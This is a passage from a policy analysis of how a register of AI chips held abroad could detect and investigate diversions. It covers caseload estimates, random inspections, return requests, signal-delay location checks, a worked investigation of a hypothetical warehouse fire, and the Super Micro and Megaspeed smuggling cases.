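The caseload depends on figures that nobody has published, so the next table gives only a rough estimate. It is based on the worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from Epoch AI, divided among about 1,000 hypothetical owners with 20,000 chips each. At an annual failure rate of 0.45 percent, about 91,000 chips would fail each year. The other assumptions are that 5 percent of failure reports lack some evidence, that owners can't find 1 chip in 10,000, and that they don't answer 5 percent of queries.

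| Source of cases | Queries a year | Investigations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with incomplete evidence | 4,500 | |
| Chips that nobody can find | 2,000 | |
| Random checks of logged failures | 1,700 | |
| Monthly failure alarms | 10 to 840 | |
| Large thefts | | 25 to 70 |
| Queries that owners can't answer | | 415 to 455 |
| **Total** | **8,200 to 9,000** | **440 to 525** |

The range for failure alarms is wide because the low figure assumes that chips fail independently, while the high figure assumes that they always fail in groups of eight. The estimate for thefts assumes about 300 chips per load and ranges from the number of chips apparently stolen in the United States each year to three times that number.

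If a query takes two hours of staff time and an investigation takes three weeks, the scheme would need 40 to 50 people. CNAS allows $300,000 a year for each government employee, so the staff would cost $12 million to $15 million a year. The White House has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald, so the cost seems manageable.

Finding qualified staff where they are needed would be harder. BIS carried out only about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, covering all types of controlled goods. In 2025, CNAS counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Around 500 investigations a year would add substantially to this workload, even if other governments handled those in their own countries.

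The estimate also depends on the failure rate. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, owners would report about a million failures, and the same rules would produce more than 70,000 queries. The registrar would then have to automate most of the queries or accept weaker evidence.

The largest cloud companies need different treatment. If a company with a million chips mislaid 1 in 10,000 each year, it would lose 100 chips a year and always be under investigation. For the perhaps a dozen companies of this size, a yearly audit of all their missing chips would make more sense than a new case every few weeks.

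### Missed diversions and unnecessary investigations

A lower threshold catches more diversions but also means investigating a larger number of honest owners. On the assumptions above, an investigation costs about $21,000 in staff time, less than the roughly $26,000 price of an H100. If preventing the diversion of a chip is worth at least the chip's price, the registrar can calculate how suspicious a loss must be to justify an investigation.

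| H100s missing | Value at $26,000 each | Chance of diversion that justifies an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26,000 | 81% |
| 16 | $416,000 | 5% |
| 100 | $2.6 million | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | $26 million | 0.08% |

This calculation loosely supports a threshold of about 16 chips. A chip's price may greatly understate the harm if it ends up in a weapons program, and the calculation assumes that an investigation would stop the diversion or recover the chips. It also leaves out the owner's costs. If answering investigators costs the owner as much as the inquiry costs the registrar, the chance of diversion needed to justify investigating a loss of 16 chips doubles to 10 percent.

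Honest owners may also stop reporting mislaid chips if each report leads to a three-week inquiry. That is one argument for a middle level where a prompt, complete answer closes the case.

The scheme would still miss some diversions. An owner of 20,000 chips could add about 30 false failures a year and have even odds of avoiding the yearly alarm, if it had 30 dead chips to hand in with convincing identities. If 50 owners did this, they could divert 1,500 chips a year. With only a monthly alarm and an assumed failure rate of 5 percent, the same owners could hide about 60,000, more than a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China in 2025.

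### Public or confidential thresholds

Someone who knows that investigations start at 16 missing chips can divert 15 without triggering one. The IAEA publishes its significant quantities but usually not its reporting limits. A registrar could similarly publish how many chips it considers significant but keep its threshold for investigation confidential.

If the limits were secret, though, honest owners couldn't plan for an investigation or check that the registrar treats them the same as their competitors. Governments in Southeast Asia might suspect that the United States had set lower limits for their companies. A court might also be reluctant to uphold a penalty based on an unpublished rule.

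A secret threshold might not stay secret. A company that files hundreds of genuine reports a year could work it out from the months in which the registrar asked questions. Former officials would also know it, and some would presumably go to work for chip owners.

The best compromise may be to publish the rules owners must follow but keep some of the methods for choosing cases confidential. Owners need to know that they must report every chip, that 16 missing chips will trigger an investigation, and what evidence to keep. They don't need to know the monthly alarm for their own fleet or which companies the registrar has linked. An independent auditor could check that officials apply the confidential parts consistently.

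Random checks work even when everyone knows about them, because a diverter who knows every threshold still can't predict which reports will be examined. If the registrar examines a random 2 percent of logged failures, someone who files 60 false ones in a year has about a 70 percent chance of having at least one examined.

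## How can a register find losses that nobody reports?

An owner who diverts chips can say nothing instead of inventing a fire or a theft, and the register will go on listing the chips at their old address. Most of the triggers in the previous section start from a loss report, so they would miss this kind of diversion.

To find unreported losses, someone has to check the chips that are supposedly still in place. The registrar can ask to see a random sample, have chips answer signals over a network, or pay owners to show regularly that they still have their chips.

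### Checking chips at random

CNAS's 2023 registry plan gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

S is the number of chips in the stock, N is the smallest number of missing chips the registrar wants to detect, p is the required chance of detecting them, n is the number of chips to inspect, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If N of the S chips are missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − N/S, and n randomly chosen chips are all present with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p, the chance of finding no missing chips, and solving for n gives the formula.

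In CNAS's example, there are 1 million chips and BIS wants a 90 percent chance of detecting 10,000 missing ones:

n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = 229.

To detect 1,000 missing chips instead, BIS would have to inspect about 2,300 chips (ln(0.1) / ln(0.999)). CNAS also wants 90 percent confidence within any six-month period, which doubles the number of chips to inspect each year.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many controlled chips are outside the United States today. CNAS estimated 1 million for 2023 and also planned for 10 million. The worldwide count of 20.2 million AI chips in the previous section is an upper limit, because it includes the many chips in American data centers.

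| Chips in the stock (S) | Missing chips to detect (N) | Inspections for 90% confidence | Inspections a year, for any six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 | 460 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 23,000 | 46,000 |
| 20.2 million | 10,000 | 4,650 | 9,300 |
| 20.2 million | 1,000 | 46,500 | 93,000 |

Under CNAS's cost assumptions, 9,300 inspections a year would cost about $13 million. The 93,000 inspections in the last row would cost perhaps $50 million to $60 million, mostly for extra staff and replacement chips. That is more than a tenth of the budget requested for BIS in fiscal 2027, but it may still be affordable.

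Random inspection is much less suited to small diversions. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting 16 missing chips among 20.2 million, the registrar would have to inspect 2.9 million. The registrar can therefore apply the 16-chip threshold suggested earlier to losses that owners report, but can't enforce it through random checks of the whole stock.

CNAS's plan amounts to inspecting about 1 chip in 2,000 each year. At that rate, an owner who has diverted 10,000 chips would almost certainly receive a request to inspect at least one of them within a year. The chance falls to 39 percent for 1,000 diverted chips and 5 percent for 100.

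The registrar can improve these odds by concentrating on riskier owners. CNAS suggests fewer inspections for trusted cloud companies, and perhaps none for people who bought eight chips or fewer. Suppose riskier owners hold 2 million of the 20.2 million chips. If all 10,000 missing chips came from this group, 460 inspections would be enough, a tenth of the number needed for the whole stock. However, the registrar could miss losses at a company it wrongly trusts.

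The formula also works for a single owner. If a company has 10,000 chips on the register and has diverted 1,000 of them, inspecting 22 at random gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. So a registrar with reason to suspect a company can check it with few inspections.

### Chips that leave the pool

Inspecting a sample of registered chips can't show whether a loss report that the registrar has already accepted is true. Suppose an owner of 10,000 chips diverts 500 and reports them shredded. The register now lists 9,500 chips, all in their racks, so inspectors could check every one and find nothing wrong.

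Random inspections may make false loss reports more attractive, because BIS will no longer ask to see a chip once it is reported lost. A registrar who introduces random inspections should therefore start checking loss reports at the same time.

A register could keep dead chips in the pool until someone certifies their destruction, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) similarly proposes that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, but only for chips fitted with a special processor that can prove how people use them. Neither approach helps with chips reported stolen, because their owners cannot hand them over.

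The pool also leaves out chips that never entered the register, including those sold before it existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records and any existing government registers. They expect it to cover most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own the great majority. The owners missed by the census would probably include many that a registrar most wants to know about.

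### Requests to return a chip

Inspectors can check a chip without traveling to it. Avellar and Grunewald describe return requests, in which BIS or an approved auditor would choose serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send in those chips. An owner might have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, using an established courier. Staff there would check its identity, look for signs of tampering and send it back. If a chip didn't arrive on time, an investigation or a visit would follow.

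Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the right country. In its version, CNAS assumes that bringing a chip back from China or Russia in time would be impractical or easy to detect. That is more plausible for some countries than others, so a single worldwide deadline probably wouldn't work.

The burden on owners seems small at CNAS's inspection rate. Avellar and Grunewald note that at the replacement rate found on the Delta supercomputer, a data center already removes about nine of every 2,000 chips a year because of faults. Returning one more for inspection would make little difference, especially if BIS lent the owner a spare. But to detect 1,000 missing chips instead of 10,000, a registrar would have to request about nine in every 2,000, which would double the number of chips removed.

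Receiving chips would also be new work for embassies. Avellar and Grunewald say embassies would need secure storage, standard procedures and staff who can recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers.

Researchers disagree about how well mail-in inspections would work. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, ranks them below on-site inspections and location checks over a network. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that mail-in inspections fall short on security.

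CSET may well be right about working chips in large data centers. But return requests are useful for a register of losses because, unlike network checks, they also work for chips that are broken or switched off. For example, an owner who says that 40 dead chips are in a cupboard can be asked to mail one.

### Checking location by signal delay

Many AI chips could show roughly where they are without being removed from the rack. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed that regulators use this information to focus investigations and find stolen or missing chips.

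In the most widely discussed method, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 600 kilometers away. It could be in a data center in Johor, just across the border, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. The real limit is tighter, because signals travel through fiber at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light.

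A slow reply shows much less about where a chip is, because a delay of 40 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in China, or that it is in Johor and the network is busy. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but a failure to confirm this is only a reason to look further.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated delay checks on H100s. It says satellite positioning is a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. Delay checks don't reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

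The cost would be modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and on-site inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did, according to Feldgoise. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up the leads, and warns that delay checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

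One risk, described earlier, is that someone extracts a chip's key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing chips by small hardware differences instead of by their keys. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that determined adversaries can interfere with delay measurements.

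*The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, raises a different objection, that giving the secure part of a chip a new network connection would expose it to attack and that the landmarks would become targets themselves. The size of this risk would depend on the design, and honest owners would bear it. The paper also notes that some controlled chips lack the secure component. The register would need to record which chips can't respond, or it would treat them all as missing.

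### What to make of a silent chip

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it has power and a network connection, so it can't respond from a crate on a ship, a warehouse shelf or a data center with no outside connection.

If 5 percent of the world's AI chips were off or disconnected on a given day, about a million would send no signal. A register could not investigate them all, but if it ignored them, diverters could easily hide chips among them. The Commerce Department might face the same problem under the Chip Security Act, and would then have to decide how long a chip on a ship or in a storeroom may go without sending a signal.

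A register could ask owners to explain silence in advance and judge it by the explanation. The periods below are only illustrations.

| Owner's explanation | What the owner records | What the registrar does |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | Carrier, destination and expected arrival | Queries the owner if the chip hasn't answered 14 days after that date |
| In storage | Address, and when the chip should return to use | Requests stored chips more often than running ones |
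| Under repair | Name of the repairer | Asks the repairer to confirm after 10 days |
| Site has no outside connection | Location and list of chips | Sends inspectors instead |
| None | Nothing | Queries after 30 days, and counts the chip as missing after 90 |

Chips in the last row would then count toward the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents that starts an investigation, even though nobody has reported them lost. The owner could restore a chip's status at any time by switching it on or mailing it in.

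The registrar should give more weight to patterns than to individual cases. If 300 chips scattered across a large fleet go offline over a month, the likely causes are faults and maintenance. But the registrar should call the owner if 300 chips in one room all go offline on the same evening and are still offline the next day. A power cut could explain it, but that is easy to check.

Aarne and Petrie also propose that chips record when they are switched on and off, and that owners explain any gaps at the next inspection. This would help only if the chip eventually returns, for example after a six-month gap in its record.

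A registrar can also check loss reports against the chips' past signals. If an owner says that 200 chips burned on 3 March, but none of them has sent a signal since 10 January, the registrar has a reason to ask where they were for those seven weeks.

### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia already has software that could supply some of these signals. In December 2025 it announced a monitoring service that owners could choose to install. The service would read data from the chips but could not change them, and Nvidia stressed that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

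The software lists an owner's chips, monitors them for faults and runs a daily check, called attestation, that each chip is genuine and unaltered. Nvidia says the software supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100, the software can therefore report temperature and errors but can't prove which chip the readings come from. The A100 isn't on the list of supported chips.

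The service is no longer entirely voluntary. On 1 December 2026 IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require it for non-US "neoclouds", which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software would verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by BIS. This is the closest thing yet to a working register of chips abroad, and it covers companies like Megaspeed. It doesn't cover American cloud companies, or front companies that buy chips without renting them out.

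Owner-installed software can report only on the servers it runs on. The useful figure for a registrar is the gap between the number of chips a company has bought and the number that report. If Nvidia's sales records show 5,000 chips going to a company and Fleet Intelligence detects 4,200, someone should ask about the other 800. Those sales records are incomplete because distributors resell chips, which is one reason CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after it changes hands. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also wants an independent third party, certified by BIS, to run the landmarks.

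Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous fault data from every fleet that uses the service. If it published failure rates by chip model, registrars would have a much better baseline for judging reports of broken chips.

### Paying owners to keep the register accurate

All these checks require the registrar to look for chips. Jones's deposit scheme instead gives owners a reason to come forward. On a $40,000 chip, the 5 percent deposit would be $2,000, which the chip's owners would get back at $400 a year for five years.

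The scheme needs the cooperation of only a few manufacturers, and it would probably work well with honest but careless owners. A company with 10,000 such chips would collect $4 million a year, more than enough to pay for good records. Someone buying a used chip would insist on registering the purchase, because otherwise the next $400 would go to the seller. Jones also proposes that owners forfeit part of the deposit when random checks find errors in their records.

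The deposit would do little to deter diversion. The gain from diverting an H100, estimated earlier at about $26,000, is thirteen times the whole deposit. For a B300 in October 2026, the estimated gain was about $240,000, compared with a deposit of roughly $3,500. The amount at stake also shrinks every year, and after three payments the owner of the $40,000 chip has only $800 left to lose.

A deposit large enough to match the H100 gain would be 65 percent of the chip's price, and honest owners would forgo interest on that money. Even a 5 percent deposit, returned in five annual payments of $400, would be worth only about $1,600 at the time of purchase to a company whose cost of capital is 8 percent a year. The company would lose about $400 per chip unless the fund paid interest.

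The warning from an unclaimed payment is probably worth more than the money, though it may not come until a year after the chip disappeared. Some payments will go unclaimed only because the owner went bankrupt or its accounting department forgot. And if owners can claim by filling in a form, only careless diverters will leave payments unclaimed. The registrar should instead require a signed message from the chip, so that each claim also serves as a yearly identity check. For older chips without a usable key, the registrar could use return requests.

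The deposit could also help with chips that owners report destroyed. Jones doesn't say what happens to the remaining payments when a chip is scrapped. If the registrar released them only after receiving a destruction certificate, the owner of a dead two-year-old chip could collect $1,200. CNAS estimates that mailing in a chip costs about $50, so most owners would presumably send it in.

Five years may be too short, however. Some cloud companies have kept chips in service for eight or nine years, and by then an owner would have no deposit left to claim. Spreading the same deposit over ten years would cover most of a chip's working life, but each payment would fall to $200.

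## How would investigators tell a real loss from a diversion?

Suppose a cloud company with 10,000 H100s reports on 6 May 2027 that a fire two days earlier destroyed 600 of them. The chips were in 75 servers, stored in a rented warehouse near Penang, Malaysia, before a planned move to a new data center. At about $26,000 each, they were worth $15.6 million. Nobody has certified their destruction, and 600 is far above any sensible threshold for an investigation, so the registrar opens one.

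The report could be true, or it could hide a diversion by the company or a theft by an employee that the company doesn't know about. It could also be partly true. If a fire destroys 400 chips, for example, someone could claim that it also destroyed 200 that had left the week before.

There seems to be no published guide to investigating such a case. The steps below combine export checks described by Avellar and Grunewald with ordinary practice in fire and fraud investigations.

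| Step | If the chips burned | If someone diverted them | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, transport, insurance and police records | Other companies' records, made before the fire, place all 600 in the warehouse | Records come mainly from the owner, or disagree about numbers and dates | Honest owners lose paperwork, and diverters forge it |
| Last signed messages | They stop when staff switched the chips off | Some stop unexpectedly early, or one arrives after the fire | Stored chips and diverted chips kept offline are equally silent |
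| Remains | The debris contains 600 processors | Boards are empty, or hold a different model | Heat may have made the identifiers unreadable |
| Interviews | Accounts agree with the records on the main points | People who supposedly handled the servers can't describe them | Honest witnesses forget things or fear for their jobs |
| Earlier owners | The seller can show delivery and payment | The seller has hidden links to the owner, or can't show that it had the chips | Small resellers may have closed |
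| Watch on repair, warranty and resale | No identifier reappears | One may reappear, perhaps years later | A copied label can look like a surviving chip |

### The desk review

Investigators would start with documents, because they can get many of them before arranging a visit. They would look for each of the 600 identifiers in the maker's sales records, the shipping papers, the warehouse's intake log and the list the owner gave its insurer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building, but 600 is few enough for investigators to trace them all.

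Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness, partly because companies can forge the papers. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge documents to cover up server exports to China. The nine include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). A delivery record is therefore better evidence if investigators get it directly from the trucking company.

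Weight is harder to fake. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so 75 such servers weigh almost 10 tonnes. Somebody must have hired trucks to move that much and used a forklift to unload it.

The owner's insurance claim may differ from its report to the registrar. If the company told the registrar that it lost 600 chips and told its insurer 480, at least one figure is wrong. Investigators should also ask about any recent increase in cover, although an owner who had just filled a warehouse with servers would have a good reason for it. If there was a fire, the fire service may be able to tell whether someone started it deliberately, but a finding of arson wouldn't show who did it or what was inside the building.

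Authorities occasionally have their own record of a shipment. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. A tracker could show that a crate never reached Penang, but one hidden in the packaging shows only where the packaging went. According to Reuters' sources, officials used trackers only in selected shipments that they were already investigating, so most loss investigations would not have one.

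In the Penang case, all 600 identifiers match Nvidia's sales records, and the trucking company confirms that it delivered 75 servers on 21 April.

### When the chips last sent a signal

According to the registrar's own log, however, only 480 of the 600 chips sent a signed message on 20 April, the day staff switched them off for the move. The other 120, from 15 servers, last sent one on 1 March. The company says those servers were spares, and the register lists them as stored since March.

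That explanation is plausible, and without the fire nobody would have questioned it. It does give the investigators 15 servers to look for first. A signed message from any of the 600 chips after 4 May would be much stronger evidence, unless someone had copied the chip's key.

### The site visit

Warehouse fires typically reach about 1,000 to 1,200°C. Aluminum melts at 660°C, so many heat sinks would melt. But steel cases would mostly warp, and silicon doesn't melt until about 1,400°C. Investigators should therefore expect to find 75 steel cases and hundreds of cracked processors. If the owner says the fire left nothing, investigators should ask who cleared the site and where the debris went.

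Investigators need to count the processors, not just the cases, because a case can be empty. An H100's main piece of silicon measures about 8 square centimeters, among the largest in production, and Nvidia's engineers could probably tell it from an older model's even when it is broken.

They should also open all 75 cases if they can. If 15 were empty, opening ten at random would give a 91 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one were empty, the chance would be 13 percent.

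Here, 60 of the cases contain eight processors each, 480 in total. The other 15 contain boards with no processors. Nine of those 15 still have readable serial numbers, and all nine belong to servers that stopped communicating in March.

A short calculation shows how much this changes. Bayes' rule gives the odds that someone removed chips before the fire:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if someone removed chips ÷ chance if nobody did).

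Suppose that one large fire report in ten conceals a removal, so the odds start at 1 to 9. Complete paperwork might accompany 80 percent of honest reports and 60 percent of dishonest ones. The odds become

1/9 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.083,

which is a probability of about 8 percent. Empty boards might turn up in half of all removals but only 1 percent of honest cases, for example because technicians had taken out failed chips and forgotten to report it. Then the odds are

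0.083 × 0.5/0.01 = 4.2,

or about 81 percent. All these inputs are guesses, but the paperwork barely changes the probability, while the empty boards raise it tenfold.

The investigators should also visit the company's data center, where the register lists the other 9,400 chips. If they count 9,520 there, they may have found the missing 120. Working chips can sign a message on the spot, which Avellar and Grunewald consider stronger evidence than a serial number. They also discuss live video inspection, which costs less but is easier to stage. At a burned warehouse, video could help investigators preserve the scene until they arrive, but they would still need to open the cases.

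### Interviews

Investigators should separately interview the people who packed the servers, drove them, guarded them and reported the loss. They should ask questions whose answers they can check against records, such as who held the keys or how many trips the truck made. They should also confirm each interviewee's identity. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

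The company's storeroom manager says that technicians took the 120 chips out in March because they were faulty, and that a courier returned them to Nvidia. But Nvidia has no record of receiving them, and only the manager had a key. The directors say they knew nothing about it.

A registrar might not get any further without the police, who can obtain phone messages. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly discussed quantities, destinations and concealment in encrypted messages. In another case, three people were arrested in March 2026 over the planned purchase of 750 servers. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one of them sent a draft sales pitch to another, who allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

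### Earlier owners and later sightings

The company had bought the 15 servers second-hand, so the investigators contact the seller. They clear the seller because the seller can show payment and delivery, and the chips sent signals from the company's data center for months after the sale. If the chips had never sent a signal from there, the investigators would have had to ask whether the sale took place.

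Investigators would find it harder to trace chips through a longer chain of owners. Avellar and Grunewald explain that US rules also apply to foreign resellers, but that tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A manufacturer generally isn't liable for what later owners do unless it knew of a planned diversion.

The last step is to wait. The registrar puts the 120 identifiers on a list that repairers, manufacturers and resellers can check. If 0.45 percent of the chips fail each year, the replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer, and a quarter of the failed ones reach somebody who checks the list, the expected number of sightings over three years is

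120 × 0.0045 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.4.

That gives a one-in-three chance of at least one sighting, by the Poisson formula, or an 87 percent chance if 600 chips were diverted. Because Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, their owners may go to independent repairers, so the list would be of little use unless it reached those repairers too. Resale would raise the chance of a sighting, but a chip that works well in a hidden data center may never reappear.

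The investigators in the Penang case are lucky, because in October a repairer in Bangkok comes across a faulty H100 that is on the list. Its sales papers lead back to a company owned by the storeroom manager's brother.

The registrar can now close part of the case. It records 480 chips as destroyed, with a note that the processors were counted but not individually identified. It lists 119 as stolen and one as recovered, then passes the manager's file to the police. The directors may have known more than they admitted, but nothing found so far shows that they did.

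### Why labels and counts are not enough

The alleged Super Micro diversion shows how replica servers could fool a physical inspection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the manufacturer's own compliance team as a target of the deception. Prosecutors allege that the defendants later reused some of the replicas from that team's audit for the Commerce Department's inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels might have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works and inspecting the labels for tampering.

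Prosecutors also allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The manufacturer's audit took place in August, and the first charges followed in March 2026. An investigation this slow is unlikely to stop the shipment, though it may lead to a conviction.

The case was unresolved as of 8 December 2026. Wally Liaw denies the charges, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The Korea Times reports that Steven Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, is at large and that the authorities describe Shuwei Shao as a fugitive.

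Willy Sun pleaded guilty in October to charges including conspiracy to obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

### The Megaspeed inquiries

The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to find out where chips went, even when the authorities have the seller's records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

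Accounts of that handover differ. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the halt to the Justice Department's request. The two departments said they issued their statement partly to correct inaccurate reports. Both accounts could be true, since a lawyer's complaint and a criminal inquiry can overlap. A registrar could avoid some of this doubt by recording who paused an investigation and why.

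Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed told Newsweek that the chief executive whom the agents interviewed left on 30 August 2025 and no longer has any role there (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). That reply doesn't explain the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia had not catalogued.

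The December indictment announced by the US Department of Justice links Megaspeed to the Super Micro case, but Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. More than two years after the first inquiry began, there is no public finding about where the uncatalogued GPUs are.

### Who would do the work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, up from about 1,000 in 2021. Officers at US embassies and consulates carried out 88 percent of them. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025. If there were 12 all year, each made about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days, so few of those checks can have resembled the Penang investigation.

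The roughly 500 register investigations a year estimated above would occupy more than 30 people full-time if each took three weeks. Criminal cases would take far longer. A defense lawyer told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop. BIS's domestic offices are small too. A former senior agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that most have about 10 to 12 agents.

BIS will probably get more money. According to Mondaq, it requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million the year before. Mondaq says the money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 officers abroad, among other staff. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides slightly less, $414.2 million. Mondaq describes the requested 1,077 positions as additions, but Gerut says the request would double the workforce. Gerut's account fits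 better with the 585 funded positions that GAO, Congress's auditor, counted in 2024. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

Private auditors could do some of the investigating. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors to check documents and inspect sites, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor would need to know enough about fires and AI servers to notice an empty board. If the owner chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would also have a reason to overlook one. The registrar could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all owners pay into.

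BIS and private auditors need the host government's consent to enter a Malaysian warehouse, and only the local police can compel a guard to talk or seize a door log. The joint visit to Megaspeed shows that such cooperation is possible. If a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, a policy announced in October 2022 allows BIS to add the company to a list that makes American exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to a stricter list. This punishes a company for its government's decision, but it also stops a diverter from benefiting from the refusal.

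### What happens to the owner

Most investigations would probably end with a corrected record. The next table compares the possible outcomes with BIS's figures for fiscal 2025, which cover all controlled goods, not only AI chips. BIS's list of convictions, for example, includes people who smuggled guns to Mexico.

| Outcome | When it would fit | Nearest BIS figure |
|---|---|---|
| Entry confirmed | Remains and records account for the chips | None published |
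| Entry left open | Nobody can show what happened | None published |
| Warning | The report was late or careless, with no sign of diversion | 455 warning letters |
| Civil penalty | The owner made a false report or an illegal transfer | 53 actions, $108 million |
| Denial of further chips | The owner is too great a risk to supply | 29 denial orders, all after convictions |
| Prosecution | There is evidence of a deliberate crime | 65 convictions |

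BIS can impose large penalties. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegal shipments worth $126 million. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments. If the Penang company had sold all 600 chips to a forbidden buyer for $15.6 million, the same rule would allow a fine of up to $31.2 million.

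Denying an owner further chips can work faster. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which lasts up to 180 days and is renewable, before a case reaches court. Manufacturers can act sooner still, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the prices per GPU used earlier, that is roughly 11,000 to 23,000 GPUs. Other suppliers may have sold them, or Megaspeed may have ordered some before the ban. To be effective, a denial has to reach every seller, including resellers.

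The authorities sometimes also recover the chips. In the Florida case described earlier, they stopped a shipment of 50 H200s and are seeking to keep them, but they presumably can't recover the 400 A100s that prosecutors say had already gone to China.

### Owners who are victims of theft

An employee stole 120 chips from the Penang company, which then had to give investigators access to its records, data center and staff. Another owner who saw this might decide not to report a theft.

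An owner that didn't report a theft would probably get away with it. If thieves took 10 chips, the chance that inspectors would ask for one of them within a year is about 0.5 percent at the inspection rate in CNAS's plan. A register therefore depends on owners reporting thefts, and the registrar should make reporting a theft cheaper and safer than hiding it.

The most useful safeguard may be a rule that having chips stolen is not itself an offense. An owner that reports a theft within a day, preserves the evidence and answers questions would face no penalty for the loss. BIS already reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose violations, and a theft victim should be treated at least as leniently. The owner would lose this protection if the report turned out to be false.

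The registrar should also let victims keep buying chips during an inquiry, unless there is evidence against the owner itself. A cloud company that has lost 300 chips to hijackers needs replacements to serve its customers. The registrar could approve the replacements with extra checks on delivery. If it blocks purchases, someone independent should review the decision within, say, 30 days.

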